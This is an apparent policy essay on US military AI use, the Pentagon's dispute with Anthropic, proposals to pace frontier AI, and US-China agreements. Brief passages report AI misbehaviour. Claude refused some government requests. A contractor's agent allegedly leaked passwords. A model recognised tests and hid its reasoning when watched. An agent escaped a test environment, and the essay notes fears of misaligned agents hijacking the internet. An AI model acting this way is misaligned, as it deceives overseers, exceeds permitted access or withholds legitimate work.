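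Some of the department's new rules are more careful. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software guidance that took effect in September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons keeps legal reviews but sets a target of about 10 days for them.

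Commercial models have also spread widely. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) reports that the department also planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Another project is developing AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The public knows little about the terms of the department's dealings with AI companies. *The Intercept* had to sue to obtain records of those with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

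### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's first frontier AI suppliers. The department began using the company's Claude models in March 2025 and signed a contract with Anthropic that July. In September 2025 the department demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

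Both sides had concerns about reliability. Amodei argued that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the two limits concerned broad areas of use.

Pentagon officials worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order when they needed it. They had some evidence. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), court records describe Claude refusing government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept the two limits.

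The talks collapsed in late February 2026, just before the United States went to war with Iran. Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. On 28 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement to deploy AI on classified networks.

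On 4 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Military contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their work for the department (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under that law. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had violated the company's right to free speech.

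The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers disruption or manipulation of a system by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it performing tasks the military considered necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing a restriction isn't the kind of threat the law covers.

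Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse was writing, so the ban on using Claude in military work remained in force.

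The two sides still describe the dispute differently. That same day Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have been describing the company's standard terms rather than its last offer.

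Anthropic's refusal lost it military business but didn't leave the Pentagon short of AI. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks collapsed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials expected to move all classified work to other suppliers within weeks. One company's refusal can't restrain the military if a competitor will sell it a similar model on the government's terms.

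The courts ruled on the government's treatment of a supplier but left open whether it is safe to put AI in autonomous weapons, so they haven't filled that gap. Trump's June memorandum would weaken suppliers further. It tells agencies to write contracts that stop companies from disabling or materially changing an AI system, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies. Congress could set limits that the Pentagon can't waive, but for now the main limits specific to autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's own directive.

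### What the public knows about use and errors

Bloomberg and CNBC reported that the US military used Claude in its operations against Iran. Al Jazeera reported that the military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. These reports don't show which decisions Claude influenced or how often it was wrong.

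A strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. No public evidence ties the strike to AI, but outsiders cannot tell whether AI played a role without the records of how officers chose the target.

*WIRED* reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. If *WIRED* is right, the contractor connected the agent through carelessness, and the Pentagon never decided to deploy it.

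### China's military

China's military use of AI is even harder to assess. Researchers at Georgetown University counted 2,857 AI-related contracts the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Contract notices show what officers wanted to buy, but seldom whether it worked or troops used it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese military purchasing documents mentioned DeepSeek's models, so the US and Chinese militaries are both drawing on their country's commercial AI.

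China publicly supports human control of weapons. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, kill indiscriminately and can't be stopped once they start. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would rule out very little. A Chinese position paper from 2021 called for weapons to remain under human control, but China has published no review process comparable to Directive 3000.09. The American military is therefore more open about its rules, though this doesn't show which military follows its rules more carefully.

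### The dangers of delay and haste

Adopting AI slowly can also lead to deaths. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An army that can't stop hundreds of drones at once will lose soldiers whom automated defences might have saved. AI could also prevent targeting mistakes. Some experts hope software will check proposed targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine, which might reveal a school beside a naval base.

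Human pilots fly many of Ukraine's drones, so the drones' success is better evidence for buying cheap drones than for letting software choose targets. Faster targeting also leaves people less time to notice errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Officers who catch 80% of the errors would approve 10 wrong targets. If the software proposed 2,000 targets in the same time, 100 of them wrong, and the officers caught only half the errors, they would approve 50.

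Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A mistake in a command decision can also start or widen a war. If American and Chinese ships both let software respond to threats, a false alarm on one could draw fire from the other before either captain understood what had happened. So the case for speed is much stronger for shooting down incoming drones than for choosing targets in a city or deciding whether an attack has begun.

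## Whether the leader can slow down and stay ahead

The Pentagon claims to lead in military AI but still wants to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) instead called on American companies to practice "pacing", which means improving AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. He also argued, in a passage Qian quotes at the start of her essay, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more.

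### What Amodei would do with the time

Companies that pace would still train and sell new models, but they would take the time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
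3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that only the first of the three steps binds Anthropic alone. That step is credible because it costs Anthropic money and requires it to give up confidentiality. The other two would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

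Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run laboratories more carefully, align models with human values, test them, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

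Some safety improvements don't require slowing frontier AI development. Il Foglio questions whether it takes a global agreement on the pace of development to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm at Hugging Face by using monitors it already had.

Testing is a harder problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They also found that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. To solve this, researchers would have to invent better tests rather than run the same ones for longer, and nobody knows how long inventing them would take.

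### Why slowing down may be affordable

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads China by about nine to one, rather than in research, where it leads by a few months. He also thinks slowing down might lose less time than it seems to. Accidents in 2026 led OpenAI to pause training and scrap a release, and a steadier company might have avoided both. Time spent on security would also protect the lead from theft.

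By his estimate, a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, an American company that moved half its research compute to safety would still do research at about 70% of its former speed. It could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute.

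But matching China's research speed wouldn't be enough to keep the lead, because Chinese companies also copy American advances. If American research slowed to the Chinese pace, Chinese models would improve faster than American ones until there was little left to copy.

ChinaTalk puts more weight on copying. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't quickly copy the leader's advances. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. If the leader slows down, the rider behind loses some of that help.

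A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose both countries now advance by one month of progress each month, so the lead stays at seven months. American companies then run at 70% speed for a year and make 8.4 months of progress. A follower that copies nothing makes 12 months of progress and gains 3.6 months on them. If the follower owes half its progress to the leader, only the other half continues at full speed:

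0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

It makes 10.2 months of progress and gains 1.8 months, so the American lead shrinks to 5.2.

It is an assumption that copying supplies half of a follower's progress each month. ChinaTalk estimates that copying roughly halves the gap, which is a different claim. Parrack's figures offer some support for the assumption, because a company that does research about half as fast as the leader but still keeps pace must get nearly half its progress elsewhere.

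The calculation also assumes that copying slows as soon as the leader does. In practice, Chinese companies could continue to learn from models and methods that were already public. If that kept them at full speed for the first six months, they would gain 2.7 months over the year instead of 1.8. The table shows the follower's gain, in months, for several American speeds:

| American speed for one year | Follower copies nothing | Half copied, slows at once | Half copied, slows after six months |
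|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A seven-month lead would survive any of these. But Amodei wants an extra year or two, and a year at 70% speed provides much less. At that speed, American companies would need 40 months to make 28 months of progress, a delay of one year. A follower that copied nothing would gain 12 months on them, and one that copied half its progress would gain six. A two-year delay would double those gains. On these assumptions, the United States could slow down moderately on its own, but its current lead would barely cover a one-year delay, and only if the follower copied half its progress.

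### Holding models back from release

Companies can also be more careful without slowing their research, by testing finished models for longer before releasing them to the public. ChinaTalk distinguishes these delays from limits on what goes into AI development, such as compute or the use of AI to do research. It expects limits on inputs to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Release delays would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese AI, and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

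Suppose American companies held back every model for an extra six months, which left Chinese companies with nothing new to copy during that time. If the Chinese companies again got half their progress by copying, they would lose three months of progress. The true American lead would grow from seven months to 10, but the models on sale would be six months older than before and only four months ahead of China's. Anyone who compared released models would conclude that China was catching up, and Washington might end the policy even though it was working.

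The benefit of delaying releases depends on keeping the unreleased models secret. A stolen model, or a method that an employee took to a competitor, would still help China. Release delays also don't prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face attack. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, capabilities grow as fast as before. ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count release delays as pacing.

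American companies would lose revenue from either kind of restraint. Some of it could go to Chinese companies, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from the measurement company Larridin suggesting that certain Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Customers with those tasks already have a reason to switch, whether or not the next American model is late, while customers with the hardest tasks have fewer alternatives.

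### What could go wrong

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. The 3.5-fold advantage he estimates is for one American laboratory over one Chinese laboratory. If Beijing combined four Chinese laboratories of equal size, they would have slightly more compute than the leading American one. American companies would find it harder to pool their compute, because they compete with one another and antitrust law restricts what they can agree on.

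As a country, the United States still has far more compute than China. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI. If four American companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would fall to 14. That would still leave plenty of compute for uses such as defending computer networks, but it wouldn't by itself preserve the American lead in models.

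Export controls could also fail during a slowdown. If China acquired enough chips to cut the laboratory advantage from 3.5 to 2, the American advantage in research speed would fall from about 1.9 to 1.4. Washington would probably have some warning, because companies need time to install chips and train models on them. It could then let American companies speed up. Amodei also wants to strengthen the controls, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says he supports three bills that would do so (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). But smuggling and foreign rentals have already supplied perhaps half of China's computing power, so this part of the plan needs much better enforcement than Washington has managed.

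A small lead could also disappear without anyone noticing. Estimates of the gap differ by months, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. If the US government believed its lead was seven months when it was really four, a slowdown that set American companies back five months would put China ahead. Under ordinary conditions, the United States could recover. If China were two months ahead, an American company doing research 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over two months. It could also study China's open-weight models.

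Recursive self-improvement makes that reply less reassuring, because a country that took the lead might use its models to speed up its own AI research and extend that lead. Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research considerably. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

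How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on whose research has sped up. If both countries doubled their speed and neither copied the other, an American slowdown to 70% for a year would erase the whole current lead, 7.2 months at the old pace, instead of 3.6 months. If only American companies doubled their speed, slowing to 70% would still leave them 40% faster than China, and their lead would grow. A slowdown is therefore safest if the United States starts it while Chinese companies are still short of the chips they need to automate research themselves.

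Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But The Indian Express reports that he expects to widen the American lead over three to five years. If he is right about the danger, American companies will have to decide how much to slow down while their lead is still roughly what it is now.

### How far ahead is enough?

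Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States could feel more comfortable about pacing. None had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

She thinks no lead will feel large enough as long as people add other supposed Chinese advantages to the comparison. She examines six, in talent, electricity, data, commercial use, open models and the spread of AI through the economy. On data, for example, companies in both countries begin training on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep outside companies from collecting their data. The later stages of training need specialised data, and Chinese companies still buy much of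 it, although some people believe state surveillance gives them better training data.

A claim about one of these advantages may be true but irrelevant to whether the leader can slow down. China generates more electricity than the United States, but it may not be able to use that electricity to produce a better model during a one-year slowdown. If every such claim counts against pacing, officials can always say that the country must get further ahead before slowing down.

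Qian is right that a policy of slowing down once the lead is big enough means little without a number. But a lead measured in months on a capability index isn't enough on its own. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. A higher score on a mathematics test may change nothing, while a system that could break into American weapons and evade every defence would be a serious threat even if its maker trailed on most benchmarks.

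One could still estimate the minimum lead a country needs to cover the planned slowdown, errors in measuring the gap, and the time it takes to notice trouble and return to full speed. If a year at 70% speed shortens the lead by 2.7 months, adding two months for measurement error and one for the ground lost in returning to full speed gives 5.7 months, which is less than the current lead. With the same allowances, the United States would need a lead of about 10 months to delay dangerous capabilities by a full year. These inputs are guesses, but anyone who thinks seven months is too little for a moderate slowdown should be able to say which input is too low.

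A much bigger lead might also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, according to which Beijing might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI, in order to act before the advantage became permanent. If the United States planned to widen its lead first and negotiate later, China might reasonably conclude that it had to act before the lead grew.

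### The political answers

Trump rejected the idea within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he also called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" and insisted that the United States must not lose to China. He treated the lead as a reason to keep going and didn't say how large a lead would change his mind.

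Beijing made almost the opposite objection. The *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. The newspaper ignored his proposals for cooperation, but he does want stricter controls on what China can buy. As *The New Indian Express* observes, he asks the United States in his essay to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

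The newspaper contrasts this with a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. That suggests American officials should put more effort into sharing evidence of accidents with China. But evidence from a rival may not persuade Beijing, especially if the rival is also blocking its access to chips.

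American companies have trouble agreeing among themselves too. Rodriguez explains that a company that slows down first risks losing its customers, investors and best researchers to rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A joint promise to slow development would help, but it might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a pact as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, can prohibit. An existing law that protects joint research would only partly protect the pact. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss limits on pace.

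Critics see the request as self-serving. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also quotes Amodei's view that the most effective way to pace AI development is to regulate every American frontier company. A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. It would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. Lawmakers could reduce the danger to newcomers by applying the rules only to the most capable models, although that wouldn't help a newcomer that reached the frontier.

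Amodei moved further towards legislation at the end of November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit might be a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days.

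According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A company that waited 90 days on its own could therefore lose most of its lead over its American rivals. If the law required all of them to wait, none would lose ground to another, and each wait would shorten the American lead over China by at most about three months. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but it would recur with every new generation.

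Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to go further. According to Common Dreams, they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, from the Institute for Progress, argues that the government should not slow AI lightly, but should prepare now in case automated research becomes dangerous enough to require it. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The United States would lose little of its lead by developing these tools, even if it never used them.

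## What states have agreed about AI

Governments' agreements on AI so far are mostly promises with no penalties for breaking them, and an international effort to slow AI down would have to build on these. In a declaration, a government states what it intends to do, and it breaks no law if it later changes its mind. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, though it may not provide for inspectors or punishments. States can also follow a norm without signing anything. For example, as far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed country lets only people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though no treaty requires it.

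Only the last two rows of this table are law:

| Agreement | United States | China | What it asks for | Checks or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Proposed it | Didn't join | Legal reviews, tests, a way to switch systems off | None |
| Military AI summit, A Coruña (2026) | Declined | Declined | Human responsibility for weapons, risk assessments | None |
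| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons (October 2026) | Against | Abstained | Negotiations on rules | None |
| Weapons convention's new mandate (November 2026) | Accepted | Accepted | A draft instrument within two years | None |
| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | Joined | Joined | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Joined | Joined | Talks, and a way to discuss incidents | None |
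| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Announced it | Hasn't confirmed the details | A person involved in major military operations | None |
| Bletchley summit declaration (2023) | Joined | Joined | Cooperation on AI risks | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Declined | Joined | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed, not ratified | Didn't join | Respect for human rights and democracy | Reports to other members |
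| EU AI Act (2024) | Binds its companies in Europe | Binds its companies in Europe | Bans on some uses, duties for powerful models | Investigations, fines, withdrawal from sale |

### Military AI

In February 2023 the United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. Its main demands resemble those of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the United States was largely asking other states to do what it already required of itself.

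A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost the support of both the United States and China. Both backed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint. At A Coruña, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined.

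The American position also changed at the United Nations. Each autumn the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and the full Assembly votes later. The committee's votes, from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the same campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, were:

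| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding over these years, which may partly explain the American change. The 2024 text created a new forum for discussion, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. But the Trump administration opposed milder proposals too. In December 2025 it voted against a proposal to hold informal exchanges on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

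That day the United States also voted against a demand for human control over nuclear command systems, as did Britain, France and Russia. The United States, Britain and France had promised human control in 2022, so the American vote doesn't mean that Washington wants AI to launch missiles. The resolution tied its demand to the "total elimination of nuclear weapons", and nuclear powers often oppose texts that call for disarmament.

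Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

In September 2026 a group of experts from the member states agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In October the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups wanted a one-year deadline.

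The members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. About 100 countries supported new rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding commitment, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Early on 21 November the members compromised by giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

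Existing law requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, or ones built to target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit both. Supporters of a ban could try to pass a treaty in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but it would bind only the states that joined. The nuclear ban treaty had 74 member states by October 2025, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

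### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. Six months earlier, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise as the United States, Britain and France.

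This is probably the best example of China accepting a norm that the United States had promoted, but Beijing conceded very little. There was no public sign that Xi planned to hand the decision to a computer, and few leaders would want to give up that power. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so each country can still use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, where an error could mislead the person deciding.

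The next agreement came from a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the two sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

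A more serious gap is that neither side has explained which incidents would trigger the channel or what the two sides would have to report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November the channel wasn't operating, and officials relied on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

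The dialogue could still be useful. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped later talks would cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both dangers would harm both countries, so they have reason to exchange warnings whoever is ahead. Mint reports that Bessent also said he wanted to share methods for testing advanced models, before he left for the November talks in Shenzhen.

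Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

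The first of these rules could forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile on their own, which Directive 3000.09 allows. The second might change almost nothing, because presidents and generals already order major operations. Under it, a commander could launch a thousand drones, let them choose their own targets, and still claim that a human was involved.

China's account is vaguer. Its state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is consistent with what Bessent said, but it is a proposal from Xi rather than a promise by both countries, and it doesn't mention military decisions.

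VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding, though Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration the same day that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the White House didn't answer a request for more detail, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

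There is no sign that either side gave up anything to reach the understanding. China had supported human control of weapons for years before Shenzhen, so even Bessent's version isn't clearly a Chinese concession. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States would continue to restrict China's access to chips.

### Civilian AI

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. The 16 included China's Zhipu (Z.ai), so a Chinese company accepted a Western idea, although each company sets its own limits.

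American support then weakened. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while China signed it. A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration, but Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The Trump administration has kept to that position at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can make rules. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members. At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States opposed global management of AI while China called for limits, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции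 о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador said that some major powers wanted to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

China has promoted its own institutions and rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI. The UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on such access in July 2024 with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The United States supported that resolution, and in March 2024 China had joined the consensus behind an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

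By November 2026 such agreement was harder to find. A UN committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN panel and dialogue, with China, India and Brazil in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

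The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has written a binding treaty on AI. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, but the United States hasn't ratified it. The treaty exempts national defence and lets governments exclude activities that protect national security, so it wouldn't constrain a military race even if the United States ratified it.

The EU AI Act has more practical force abroad because it also covers American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe. The EU trails the United States and China in frontier AI, so its influence comes from its hundreds of millions of fairly rich customers. But the law doesn't cover military systems.

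### Does the leader set the norms?

The United States has had the most success with countries that already share its interests. On 15 November 2026, it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI supply chains and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign. Nor did Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented chips. China's Foreign Ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

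Outside such coalitions, few countries follow the United States just because it leads in AI. When it turned against the resolution on autonomous weapons, support in the committee fell from 161 votes to 156 and then rose to 163. Israel also voted no, but most US allies didn't. The United States did help prevent a binding mandate at Geneva, but its power to do so came from the consensus rule, which gives Russia the same power even though it is far from the AI frontier.

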